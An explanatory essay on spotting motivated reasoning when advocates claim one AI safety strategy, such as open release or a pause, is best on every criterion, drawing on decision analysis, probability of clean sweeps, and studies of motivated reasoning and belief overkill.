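# Detecting motivated convergence in arguments that one AI alignment strategy is best on every criterion

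## What it means for a strategy to win on every criterion

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to make it go well. Some want to pause its development, some want to publish the most capable models for anyone to use, and some want a careful company to lead the field. Supporters of a plan usually argue that it would do the most to prevent a catastrophe, and they often add that it is also the cheapest, most realistic and fairest. The plan may be best on all these criteria, or its supporters may believe this because they want it to win, and anyone choosing between plans needs a way to tell which.

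The best-known illustration comes from outside AI. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Gregory Lewis, 2016) imagines a conversation in which Oliver argues to Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about improving human welfare. Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for that too.

What is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, so Oliver's second claim is surprising. It is more surprising because he favoured the opera before Eleanor spoke, and the new standard she introduced changed only his list of reasons. Lewis wrote for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and he thought many of them did the same thing. For example, someone who supports charities against global poverty becomes convinced that the far future matters most, then concludes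 that the same charities are the best way to help it. Lewis admits he has made such arguments himself.

An argument for an AI strategy can follow the same pattern as the opera example. Suppose Marta works for an organisation that publishes AI models. She argues that publishing is the best way to make AI safe, because thousands of outside researchers can look for faults. When a colleague says he is more worried about criminals using the models, she replies that publishing is best for that too, since defenders get the same tools. He asks about a few companies gaining too much power, and then about the country's economy, and she says publishing is best for both. Each answer has some merit, but her colleague should wonder why publishing comes first on all four criteria. He should wonder the same about an advocate of a pause who finds that pausing is the safest course, the easiest one to get through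 parliament, and no real loss to the economy.

### The strategies and the standards for judging them

In this debate, a strategy is a broad course of action meant to make advanced AI go well. A criterion is a standard for comparing strategies.

Many of the criteria are kinds of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al.) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. Misalignment risk is the danger that a capable system does something its makers did not intend. Misuse risk is the danger that a system does what its user asks when the user wants to cause harm. People also compare strategies by how much power they would concentrate in a few hands, how feasible they are, and what benefits they would forgo, such as medicines that arrive later because development slowed down.

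Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. A strategy for "frontier models" therefore covers different models from one year to the next.

Open release is one of five recurring strategies. It means publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify it. The Singapore Consensus says such models have unique benefits for research and customisation, but warns that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and that a release cannot be undone. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while NVIDIA and Hugging Face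 favour open ones.

Another strategy is for a safety-minded company to work at the frontier. Its supporters reason that somebody will build frontier AI systems anyway, and that a careful developer near the front can study the dangers and influence everyone else. Advocates of a pause or halt want frontier development to stop for a set period or until someone can show that continuing is safe. Supporters of national racing want their own country to reach the most powerful AI before its rivals do. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems safer whoever builds them. The Singapore Consensus sorts this work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures and misuse.

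These strategies overlap. A company at the frontier can run a large research programme, and some people want a pause to give research more time. But money, staff and political attention are limited, so people rank them.

### Best overall and best on everything

Officials who choose between road routes or water projects face the same kind of problem, and the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) sets out a standard way to handle it. The analyst records how each option performs on each criterion and converts each performance into a score, typically from 0 to 100. Each criterion then gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With two criteria, an option's overall value is

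V = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are its scores and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Here are three imaginary strategies, with invented scores on which higher is better:

| Strategy | Avoiding misalignment | Keeping AI's benefits | Overall value at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 45 |

One strategy dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, so the analyst can usually drop C without discussing weights. No strategy in this table dominates every rival, because A is better at avoiding misalignment and B is better at keeping the benefits. A is still best overall when the analyst weighs all the criteria equally, even though it loses to B on one of them.

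A wins only if avoiding misalignment carries more than 40% of the total weight. At 30%, B wins by 67 to 62. Two people can therefore agree on every score in the table and still prefer different strategies because they value the criteria differently.

Suppose A's score for keeping benefits were 75 instead of 50. A would then beat B on both criteria, and B would lose under any choice of weights. Dominance appeals to an advocate because someone who says "A is best on everything" doesn't have to admit that A gives up some benefits and explain why the sacrifice is worth it, as someone who says only "A is best overall" does. In this example, revising one number is enough to make the stronger claim.

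A clean sweep is the claim that one strategy comes first on every criterion considered. Suspicious convergence is Lewis's name for the unlikely claim that what is best by one consideration is also best by a different one. Both terms apply whatever the reason for the claim, but motivated convergence is a clean sweep that someone claims because they want to support the strategy, not because of the evidence on each criterion.

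An AI strategy that wins on every criterion considered may still lose on one that nobody listed. The Government Analysis Function warns that dropping a dominated option can be premature, because its method scores only benefits and leaves cost for a separate analysis. An option that loses on every listed benefit might be far cheaper than the winner.

The guide also notes that if one option were best on every criterion, people would usually have spotted it earlier and never commissioned the analysis. That gives some reason to doubt claims that one AI strategy wins on every criterion, since informed people have argued over the options for years without settling on one. However, catastrophes are harder to measure than roads, so a dominant AI strategy may also be harder to spot.

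People with different views on AI disagree about how well each strategy meets each criterion, as well as how much each criterion matters, so a dominant strategy could exist without most of them recognising it.

### Good on every criterion is a much weaker claim

It is easy to move from claiming that a strategy does well on every criterion to claiming that it is best on every criterion. Lewis illustrates the difference with veganism. One advocate says that a vegan diet is best for animal welfare, the environment, individual health and taste. Another says that it is best for animal welfare, generally better than carnivorous diets for the environment and health, worse for taste, and clearly superior all things considered. Lewis finds the second version much less suspect and much more likely to be true.

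To be generally healthier than carnivorous diets, for example, a vegan diet has to beat the way meat-eaters typically eat, but to be the healthiest diet of all, it has to beat every other diet, including one that is vegan except for a little fish each week. Lewis thinks it would be surprising if the optimal diet for health contained no animal products. A person can accept that and remain a vegan, because the case for veganism doesn't depend on it being the healthiest diet.

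AI strategies also have close alternatives. Marta could say that open release is good for security compared with keeping every model secret. To be best for security, it must also beat releasing models openly after a six-month delay, releasing all but the most dangerous ones, and giving vetted researchers access to the weights. So even on a single criterion, a strategy can be good without being best. How unlikely it is to be best on every criterion depends on how many such alternatives there are and how closely the criteria are correlated.

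### Wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while those with a directional goal want a particular answer.

Accuracy goals tend to make people more careful. Kunda describes an experiment by Philip Tetlock in which participants judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their beliefs to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. Learning this only afterwards made no difference. Wanting to be right doesn't always help, though, because people who trust a bad method or lack a better one may just apply the bad one more thoroughly.

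On Kunda's account, someone with a directional goal, who wants to reach a particular conclusion, searches memory for beliefs that would support it and combines them into new arguments where the old ones fall short. In one study she reviews, researchers led some people to believe caffeine was bad for their health and others to believe it was good. The first group reported having consumed less of it recently. A similar study of toothbrushing had the same result, though Kunda allows that those participants may have changed their attitude first and then inferred their past behavior from it.

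People reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong selected extraverts and introverts and led them to believe that one trait or the other was beneficial. Both groups then saw themselves as having more of the desirable trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

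When two strategies are nearly level on a criterion, a modest shift in judgment may be enough to change which one ranks first. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that motivated reasoning seems particularly common when information is ambiguous. The evidence on AI strategy is ambiguous in this way. For example, nobody has measured how much a pause or an open release would change the concentration of power ten years later.

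Some psychologists call all reasoning motivated, because wanting to be accurate is also a motive. Hutmacher and colleagues use the term in its usual sense, for cases where directional goals are strong and outweigh accuracy goals. They also argue that a person can have both kinds of goal at once. A researcher may badly want AI to be safe and also want her own laboratory's plan to be the one that makes it safe. A listener can infer little about the second wish from her sincerity about the first.

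### Lying, error and myside bias

Unlike a liar, Kunda's motivated reasoner doesn't know that the case is slanted. Such people maintain what psychologists call an "illusion of objectivity", failing to notice that they have consulted only part of what they know and that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had a different goal. So if Marta is a motivated reasoner, she believes all four of her answers.

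Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a table of costs, are as likely to hurt an analyst's favourite option as to help it, whereas motivated mistakes tend to help it. The direction of the mistakes is an imperfect test for motivation, though, because one honest mistake can skew several judgements the same way. Somebody who wrongly expects AI progress to stall next year might overrate the slower strategies on several criteria without wanting any of them to win.

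*Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (Ban, Mahmud and Osman, 2026) defines a closely related problem, myside bias, as processing information, evaluating evidence or generating arguments in ways that favour one's existing position. It separates this from belief bias, in which the plausibility of a conclusion affects how people judge the reasoning behind it. In the study, 57 students wore eye-tracking glasses while reading a page with arguments for and against the safety of genetically modified food. They spent more time on the side they already agreed with, returned to it more often, and afterwards produced more arguments for it. The study is small, and looking at a passage for longer doesn't show that a reader accepts it, but the results suggest that the imbalance begins while people are taking in the evidence, before they have to defend a position.

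By definition, myside bias requires only that a person hold a position, whether or not they want it to be true. In practice, belief and desire are hard to separate because people mostly want their beliefs to be true. Celniker and Ditto tried to separate them in a study described by Hutmacher and colleagues. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of that policy, and only some of them knew its results. Both prior beliefs and desires contributed to biased ratings. However, Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people may hold a belief because they want it to be true, or want it to be true because they believe it.

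Marta may have joined her organisation because she already thought openness was safest, or she may have come to think so after joining. Her four answers would sound the same either way.

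## How often one option should come first on everything

Marta's colleague can't see her motives, but before weighing her reasons he can work out how often one strategy would come first on every criterion if nobody were biased. The answer depends on the number of strategies and criteria, and on how strongly the criteria are correlated.

Suppose there are six strategies and five criteria. Each strategy is equally likely to come first on any criterion, and the ranking on one criterion gives no information about the ranking on another. Some strategy has to come first on the first criterion. The chance that the same strategy also comes first on the second is 1 in 6, and it is 1 in 6 again for each of the other three, so the chance of a clean sweep is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. For k options and m independent criteria,

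chance that some option comes first on everything = k¹⁻ᵐ

| Number of options | 2 criteria | 3 criteria | 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 81 |
| 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 1,296 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If strategies were ranked at random on each criterion, every added criterion would divide the chance that a given strategy comes first on all of them by the number of strategies. If Marta compared six strategies and then claimed that her favorite also won on one more criterion, her overall claim would become six times less likely.

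These figures give the chance that some strategy, no matter which, wins on every criterion. An advocate has a particular strategy in mind, and the chance that a strategy named in advance wins on all five criteria is 1 in 7,776, because it has to win on the first one too. But Marta may have chosen openness because it does come first on the criterion she knows best. If her colleague grants her that win, the chance that openness also wins on the other four is again 1 in 1,296.

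Statisticians who study extreme weather have the same problem. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, ask how likely it is that several weather stations all had their wettest day on the same date. The days are the options and the stations are the criteria. With the letters used here, their general formula is

chance = k × E[F(X)ᵏ⁻¹]

X is the set of scores of one randomly chosen option, F(X) is the probability that another random option scores no higher than it on any criterion, and E is the average over all the scores the chosen option might have. The exponent is k − 1 because the chosen option has to beat k − 1 rivals, and the average is multiplied by k because any of the k options could be the winner. With m independent criteria, the average is 1/kᵐ, so the formula reduces to k¹⁻ᵐ. Dombry, Falk and Zott (2015), in *On functional records and champions*,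 call an option that wins on every criterion the champion, and note that the chance of there being a champion is k times the chance that a given option is one. With six options and five independent criteria, those chances are 1 in 1,296 and 1 in 7,776.

### Criteria that go together

The criteria for AI strategies are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the five are misalignment risk, misuse risk, feasibility, cost and benefits forgone, and that the two risks always produce the same ranking, as do the other three criteria. An advocate can still list five wins, but there are only two separate rankings, and the chance that one of the six strategies comes first in both is 1 in 6. With the same strategies, a clean sweep is therefore 216 times more likely than it would be if all five criteria were independent.

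Usually the relationship is looser than that. If scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, as statisticians usually assume, a correlation of 0 between two criteria means that a strategy's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. A correlation of 1 means the two scores always rise and fall together. Suppose the scores of two strategies, A and B, are drawn independently of each other from a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two criteria. A's lead on each criterion is its score minus B's, so A wins on every criterion if all its leads are positive.

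At a correlation of 0.5, each lead behaves like the sum of two independent parts that vary equally. One part, G, is A's general advantage and is the same on every criterion. The other part is specific to the criterion: S₁ on the first, S₂ on the second, and so on. A wins the first criterion if G + S₁ is above zero, which is to say if G is larger than −S₁. So A wins all five if G is larger than −S₁, −S₂, −S₃, −S₄ and −S₅. Together with G, that makes six independent draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest. A therefore wins everything one time in six. B does so just as often, which gives a 1 in 3 chance that one of them makes a clean sweep. With m criteria, the chance is

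2/(m + 1)

If the criteria were independent, it would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16.

Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex*, quote a formula that covers other positive correlations. The chance that A's m leads are all positive is E[Φᵐ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))], where ρ is the correlation, Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that such a draw falls below z. At ρ = 0.5 the square root equals 1, so Φ(Z) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of its m-th power is 1/(m + 1), as before. Pinasco and colleagues also show that for many criteria the chance falls roughly like m raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ, far more slowly than if the criteria were independent. One of two strategies wins on all ten criteria 18% of the time when the criteria are correlated at 0.5, compared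 with once in 512 when they are independent.

Even when criteria are correlated, adding more options makes it less likely that one option will come first on all of them. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on the website Gwern.net, reports simulations with only two criteria, correlated at 0.25. The same option won both 58% of the time when there were two options, 26% when there were six and 11% when there were twenty. For the same option to win both half the time, the correlation has to be about 0.70 with six options and about 0.91 with a hundred.

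Nobody has the record of past AI strategies and their results needed to calculate such correlations, so any single figure for the chance that one option comes first on every criterion is a guess. A critic who quotes 1 in 1,296 against Marta is assuming that her criteria are unrelated, which is probably too harsh. But if she has compared openness with five serious alternatives, it would be likely to come first on every criterion only if the criteria were very closely related.

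### Lewis's scatterplot

Lewis makes the same argument with a scatter plot in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. Each point is an option, plotted by its score on one consideration horizontally and its score on another vertically. If the two scores are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud. If they are perfectly correlated, the points lie on a straight line, and the top option is best on both. Most real pairs of considerations are somewhere in between, and their points form an ellipse that slopes upwards. Because the end of an ellipse is rounded, the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

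Lewis gives two reasons for the rounding. First, people who push for the very top on one measure often sacrifice the other. In the general population, good runners tend to be good throwers, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Second, chance is enough to put different people at the top of each measure, even without a trade-off.

His earlier essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) explains how this can happen by chance. In its example, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally and are unrelated. Ten people are four standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. Several of the 500 are probably also two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but probably none of the ten are. Those several have a total of five, while a typical member of the ten, with average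 conscientiousness, has four. The richest person is therefore very intelligent but not the most intelligent. Lewis sees the same pattern in tennis, where fast servers tend to win but the players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best of their time.

The single safest AI strategy corresponds to the ten geniuses. Several others are nearly as safe, and one of them is likely to be cheaper or easier to carry out.

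Lewis writes that a double winner is more likely when there are few options, when the considerations are closely related, or when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. He credits the third condition to Owen Cotton-Barratt and reasons that heavy tails stretch the ellipse out until it comes closer to a point.

Heavy tails make it more likely that one option comes first on everything only if the same option has the enormous scores on every criterion. In the rainfall formula of Dombry and colleagues, stretching the scale of one criterion without reordering the options doesn't change the chance that one option wins on all of them, so a few enormous scores on one criterion make no difference by themselves. One option can have enormous scores on every criterion when a single cause has very large effects on all of them. If strategies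 differed greatly in how likely they were to lead to human extinction, the one that best prevented it might also be best for the economy and for liberty, because extinction would end both. But if the enormous scores on each criterion have separate causes, different strategies will have them. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* ran some simulations and found that the top scorer on a predictor was a less reliable guide to the top outcome when the distributions were heavy-tailed.

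Dombry and colleagues also work out the chance for a model in which extremes do tend to arrive together. A parameter α runs from near 0, where the criteria almost always agree, up to 1, where they are independent. As the number of options grows, the chance that one option wins all m criteria approaches

(1 − α/1) × (1 − α/2) × … × (1 − α/(m − 1))

With five criteria and α = 0.5, the chance of a clean sweep is about 27%, and adding more rivals doesn't push it towards zero as it would if scores were normally distributed. So a clean sweep over many rivals is believable if the strategy's advantage comes from a single large effect on every criterion, and its supporters should be able to say what that effect is.

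Lewis points out that if all you know about an option is that it is best for one purpose, it is still your best guess for another, even though that guess is probably wrong. In the Gwern.net simulation, with six options and a correlation of 0.25 between the criteria, the winner on the first criterion has a 26% chance of winning the second, while the other five average about 15% each. So Marta's colleague may reasonably doubt that openness is best for the economy without having a better candidate.

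### Mistakes in an honest assessment

All of this concerns how the strategies really rank. People can only estimate the ranking, and they make mistakes.

Suppose one strategy really is the best on all five criteria, and an honest assessor has a 0.8 probability of judging each criterion correctly. If her mistakes are independent, she gets all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The other two times in three, she will report that the strategy loses on at least one criterion, because any mistake about which strategy comes first counts against it. To have an even chance of ranking it first on all five, she would need to be right about 87% of the time on each.

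An honest assessor can also report a clean sweep by mistake. Suppose there are only two strategies, and A is better on four criteria and worse on the fifth. If the assessor has an independent 80% chance of judging each criterion correctly, she reports a clean sweep for A when she is right about the first four and wrong about the fifth. The probability of this is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%.

These calculations assume that her mistakes are independent, but one wrong forecast can make several judgements wrong. In the extreme case, she is right about everything or wrong about everything, so when one option really is best on every criterion, she reports this 80% of the time. People whose judgements all depend on one forecast will rank one option first on everything more often than people who assess each criterion separately, even if both groups are equally honest and accurate.

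### What a shortlist implies

So far the six strategies have been treated as if they were chosen at random. In practice, people have already rejected many bad ideas by the time they debate a shortlist, and dominated options are the easiest to reject.

People seem to be good at spotting an option that is best on everything when they can see all the scores. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) compares experimental choices in which one option dominated the other with choices in which neither did. When the options had several attributes or were payments at different dates, no choice with a dominant option showed a significant violation of dominance relative to the choices without one. Dominance was harder to spot among lotteries, where 10% of the choices with a dominant option showed at least one significant violation. AI strategies are probably more like the lotteries, since their results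 are uncertain.

How many options should survive once people have dropped the dominated ones? With two independent criteria, the answer for six options takes only a few steps. Line the options up by their score on the first criterion, best first. Nothing dominates the option at the front. The second in line survives if it beats the first on the other criterion, which has a probability of 1/2. The third has to beat both of those ahead of it, with a probability of 1/3, and so on down the line. The expected number of survivors is

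1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45

A theorem in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives the expected number of survivors when one more criterion is added. For six options, it is the sum of the expected numbers for one through six options under the existing criteria, each divided by its number of options.

| Independent criteria | Expected survivors among six options |
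|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 5.26 |

With five criteria, fewer than one of the six options is dominated on average. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) finds that when there are very many options, dominated ones disappear once the number of criteria rises well above 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options. For six options this threshold is about five criteria, but that figure is only a rough guide because six is far fewer than the result assumes.

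If strategies' scores on five criteria were unrelated, people could rule out hardly any strategies without arguing about which criteria matter most. If one strategy were plainly best on everything, they could rule out all the others at once. The debate about AI is more like the first case, with many strategies still in contention, which suggests that the strategies involve real trade-offs. But strategies can also stay in contention because people disagree about the facts or have money or careers invested in them. The number still in contention is therefore stronger evidence that no strategy is obviously best on everything than that no such strategy exists.

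A shortlist also changes how the criteria correlate. A comment on *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of the SAT, an American university admission test. Over the whole population, people who do well in the mathematics section tend to do well in the verbal section. Within one school the relationship reverses, because the school admits students with similar total scores, so those with low mathematics scores need high verbal scores to get in. Something similar probably happens with AI strategies. Nobody campaigns for one that is both dangerous and expensive, so the dangerous ones still under discussion tend to have another advantage, such as low cost. With only two strategies and two criteria, a correlation of −0.5 between the criteria reduces the chance that one strategy is best on both from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3.

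### Ordinary explanations of a clean sweep

A strategy can still win on every criterion simply because the alternatives are weak, whatever its supporters want. Lewis remarks that if Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, nobody would be surprised if the opera came out best on many considerations. Similarly, when a company compares its plan only with doing nothing, the plan does win, but the comparison shows only that it is better than doing nothing.

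Someone may also have designed the strategy to do well on every criterion. A committee that writes its plan last can copy the best part of each earlier plan, and if those parts don't conflict, the result may beat every earlier plan on every criterion. People do design policies to serve two goals. A commenter on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* cites a randomised trial in Uganda that paid farmers to conserve the forest they owned. The payments gave the farmers an income and prevented carbon dioxide emissions for $0.46 a ton.

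The same commenter doubts that combined programmes are generally the best use of money, and mentions the Tinbergen rule, under which a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. Aid might do more for poor people than a combined programme would by paying for a gas-fired power station, and a separate fund might do more for the climate by protecting rainforest. To come first on every criterion, a strategy designed for all of them has to beat each specialised option on the criterion that option was designed for. It probably won't unless the specialised options are poor or nobody has proposed them.

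Sometimes several criteria improve for the same reason. A measure that delayed a dangerous AI system by two years would give researchers longer to test it, legislators longer to write rules and companies longer to repair the software it might attack. The measure could unsurprisingly come first on all three, and the formula should count them as roughly one criterion. The delay would worsen a fourth criterion, benefits forgone.

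Another reader of Lewis's essay defends veganism along these lines. The reader argues that animals evolved to stay alive, not to be eaten, and use much of their food to move and think instead of growing flesh. Farming them therefore takes more land and water than growing plants and causes more emissions, and the animals suffer because they evolved to avoid being prey. All of these problems follow from how animals evolved. The reader adds that this doesn't make vegan food healthier or tastier, and that it may be merely adequate on both. Anyone who uses a shared cause to explain why one option comes first on every criterion can likewise check which criteria that cause affects.

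Criteria may also overlap so much that they are nearly the same. Lewis would not be very surprised if the best 100-metre runner were also the best over 200 metres, but he would be surprised if the same athlete also threw the discus furthest. An advocate who reports wins on national security, technological leadership and economic competitiveness may be counting one win three times.

The breadth of the strategy also matters. One commenter objected to Lewis's veganism example because there are many vegan diets. The best diet for animals, the best for the environment and the best for taste might all be vegan, even if they were three different diets. Lewis agreed that a win by a large class is less surprising than a win by a single option. He still found it odd for vegan diets to keep winning, since most possible diets include some animal products.

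"Open release" also covers several different policies. Immediate release might help outside research most, while delayed release might be best for security, and a developer can't do both with the same model. So Marta could be right that some form of openness is best on each criterion, even if no single policy is best on all of them.

### The dispute over co-benefits

Some critics think people give Lewis's argument too much weight, because many good policies serve several goals. One of the best climate charities also seems to be among the best at reducing air pollution. Treating children for intestinal worms seems to help their education as well as their health. Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, could spare animals and also reduce emissions if it were made with clean energy.

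The reply is that these policies are good for both goals but optimal for only one. Taking the sulphur out of diesel fuel greatly improves air quality but does little for the climate. Switching from coal to gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but carbon emissions only about twofold. Someone who wanted meat substitutes to prevent the most suffering would probably replace chicken first, depending on how they value different animals, while someone concerned about the climate would start with beef. The worm treatment example has a different weakness. Much of the case for treatment was already that treated children would earn more as adults, presumably because they learned more at school, so better education is hardly a separate benefit.

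One critic accepted that the best option for one goal is unlikely to be the best for another. But the critic argued that if there is good evidence that a policy is the best for one goal, and perhaps that it is very good for a second, people should expect it to do well on a related third goal, and it may even be the best. This inference matters most when all the direct evidence about the third goal is speculative, because people could otherwise rely on that evidence.

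The narrower claim applies to AI strategies because much of the evidence about them is speculative. It is also close to Lewis's own point about best guesses. If openness had a strong record on two criteria, Marta could reasonably expect it to do fairly well on a third that nobody can measure, provided the third was related to the other two. She would have less reason to expect it to come first, particularly against five rivals.

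The defenders of Lewis's argument also question whether the goals need to be separate. A death from air pollution is as bad as a death from climate change, so a donor could choose the policy that saves the most lives in total, which might be one that comes second on both goals.

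## How support for an option spreads to unrelated judgements

During the Cold War, Americans argued about whether to ban nuclear weapons tests. Supporters of a ban believed that testing seriously endangered people's health, would not lead to much better weapons, and increased international tension. Most opponents disagreed on all three points. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that there is no reason for these beliefs to go together. The harm that fallout does to children doesn't depend on how much engineers learn from a test. If people had judged each point separately, many would have concluded that tests were dangerous but militarily valuable, or that they were harmless but had little military value.

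Jervis called this belief overkill. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2009) quotes the test-ban passage in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* and explains that people who start to favour an option adjust their other beliefs until none counts against it. In the test-ban debate, both camps claimed that all three points favoured their side, but at most one camp could have been right about all three.

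Unrelated beliefs can also line up for a more innocent reason. A newspaper reader might have taken all three opinions from one physicist she trusted, without adjusting any of them to fit the others. So the pattern across a population doesn't show how each person came to hold those opinions. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalls that Democrats in the 1950s criticised President Eisenhower both for missing chances to negotiate and for neglecting military strength. He now finds both charges questionable, and wonders whether he himself believed them because he wanted to join his fellow Democrats in finding as much fault with the Republicans as they could.

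### Baron's hypothetical candidates

Baron looked for belief overkill in people's judgements of invented politicians, about whom nobody could already have an opinion. Shortly after the 2004 US election, 171 people each completed 36 web pages for $4. Every page described two candidates who differed on one moral issue and one non-moral issue. On one page, for example, Candidate 1 wanted a constitutional amendment defining marriage as between a man and a woman, and also wanted higher taxes on high incomes. Candidate 2 opposed both. The 36 pages covered every pairing of six moral issues with six non-moral ones.

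Subjects said which candidate they preferred, then rated on a five-point scale how far the marriage and tax issues each favoured one candidate or the other. If belief overkill occurs, someone who likes Candidate 1 because of marriage should also come to see that candidate's position on tax a little more favourably.

Baron predicted each rating from ratings on other pages, rather than from the other answer on the same page, because people tend to repeat the answer they have just given. For example, to predict how a subject would rate the tax issue on the page that paired it with the marriage amendment, he used the subject's ratings of the amendment on the five pages that paired the amendment with something else, such as health insurance or fuel efficiency. Party loyalty would not produce the effect he was looking for, because every candidate combined a conservative position with a liberal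 one, and a loyal Republican or Democrat would like only one of the two.

Moral issues affected the ratings of non-moral ones. For each one-point increase in the moral rating, the non-moral rating moved 0.094 points towards the same candidate. The effect in the other direction was 0.011 points, just short of statistical significance. Baron cautions against reading much into the difference, because he had not matched the two sets of issues.

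Both effects are small. Going by the larger figure, a subject who strongly favoured the marriage amendment and one who strongly opposed it, four points apart on that issue, would differ by less than 0.4 points on tax. In under 6% of cases, subjects reversed themselves outright, counting a position in a candidate's favour after generally counting it against others, or the other way round. These reversals tended to go the expected way. When subjects strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals helped that candidate, though such reversals made up only 3% of all cases.

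Subjects reported a conflict, with one issue favouring each candidate, on only a third of the pages. Baron had expected more, since every page mixed the two parties' positions. Some subjects must have sincerely felt no conflict, because a person can both oppose same-sex marriage and want to tax the rich, and a person with no view on one of the issues has no conflict to report. A quarter of subjects reported a conflict on 7% of the pages or fewer, and another quarter on 56% or more. Those who reported less conflict showed more belief overkill, although this was clear only after Baron allowed for how quickly they answered.

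A bias this small would rarely change a single verdict, but it affects every verdict, so it has a larger effect on the chance that one strategy wins on all the criteria. Suppose someone compares two AI strategies, A and B, that are about equally good on five unrelated criteria, and decides that A is better on the first. If she then judges the other four without bias, the chance that she favours A on all of them is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If her preference for A raises the probability of each verdict for A from 50% to 55%, the chance is 9%. At 65% it is 18%, nearly three times the chance without bias.

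Baron also found signs of belief overkill in national surveys. In 1972, Americans' views on abortion were almost unrelated to their party (a correlation of −0.05) or to whether they thought the government should guarantee everyone a job (−0.03). By 2004 those correlations had risen to 0.19 and 0.12, with opponents of abortion more likely to be Republicans and to oppose the guarantee. The correlation with views on government health insurance rose from 0.06 to 0.10, which could be due to chance. Baron suggests that voters joined the Republicans because of abortion and then accepted the party's economic positions.

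If voters changed party over abortion, that would explain the new link between views on abortion and party, even if none of them changed their mind about economics. It would not explain the new link between views on abortion and views on jobs. Belief overkill might have caused that link, but it might also come from younger voters who grew up hearing politicians present the two positions together. The experiment is better evidence because the same people rated the same position differently depending on what accompanied it.

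### How an early lead grows

Baron didn't try to establish how this happens in people's minds, but other psychologists have studied it by watching people make decisions. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) gave some people a reason to prefer one option before they learned anything else about it. These people then interpreted new information in its favour. People who began with no preference did the same as soon as they started to favour one option. Psychologists call this information distortion.

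People can distort information in favour of an option before they choose it, which differs from the better-known habit of talking up a choice afterwards. In *Predecisional distortion of product information* (1998), Russo, Meloy and Medvec gave people fairly equivocal information about two made-up brands, one feature at a time. People distorted it in favour of whichever brand was ahead, about twice as much as people typically do after a choice. They did so even when they didn't have to choose a brand.

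Some arithmetic shows how such a lead can grow. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, contrasts distortion with Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule says that

new odds = old odds × strength of the new evidence

and the strength of the evidence must not depend on the old odds. Suppose someone with no opinion reads five reports on AI strategies A and B, each about a different criterion. The first favours A by 2 to 1 and the other four are neutral. The odds should stay at 2 to 1, which makes her 67% confident in A. But if she reads each neutral report as favouring the current leader by 1.25 to 1, she finishes at 2 × 1.25⁴, or about 4.9 to 1, and is 83% confident. She will also say that A won on all five criteria, when it won on one and tied on four. If the first report had favoured B by the same amount, she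 would be 83% confident in B and would report a clean sweep for that.

The numbers in this example are invented, but experiments reviewed in DeKay's *Predecisional Information Distortion* (2015) show that the order of information can change what people choose. When everyone saw the same information but researchers varied whether the early items favoured one option or the other, the share of people choosing an option typically moved by 20 to 30 percentage points. Studies of physicians are the main exception.

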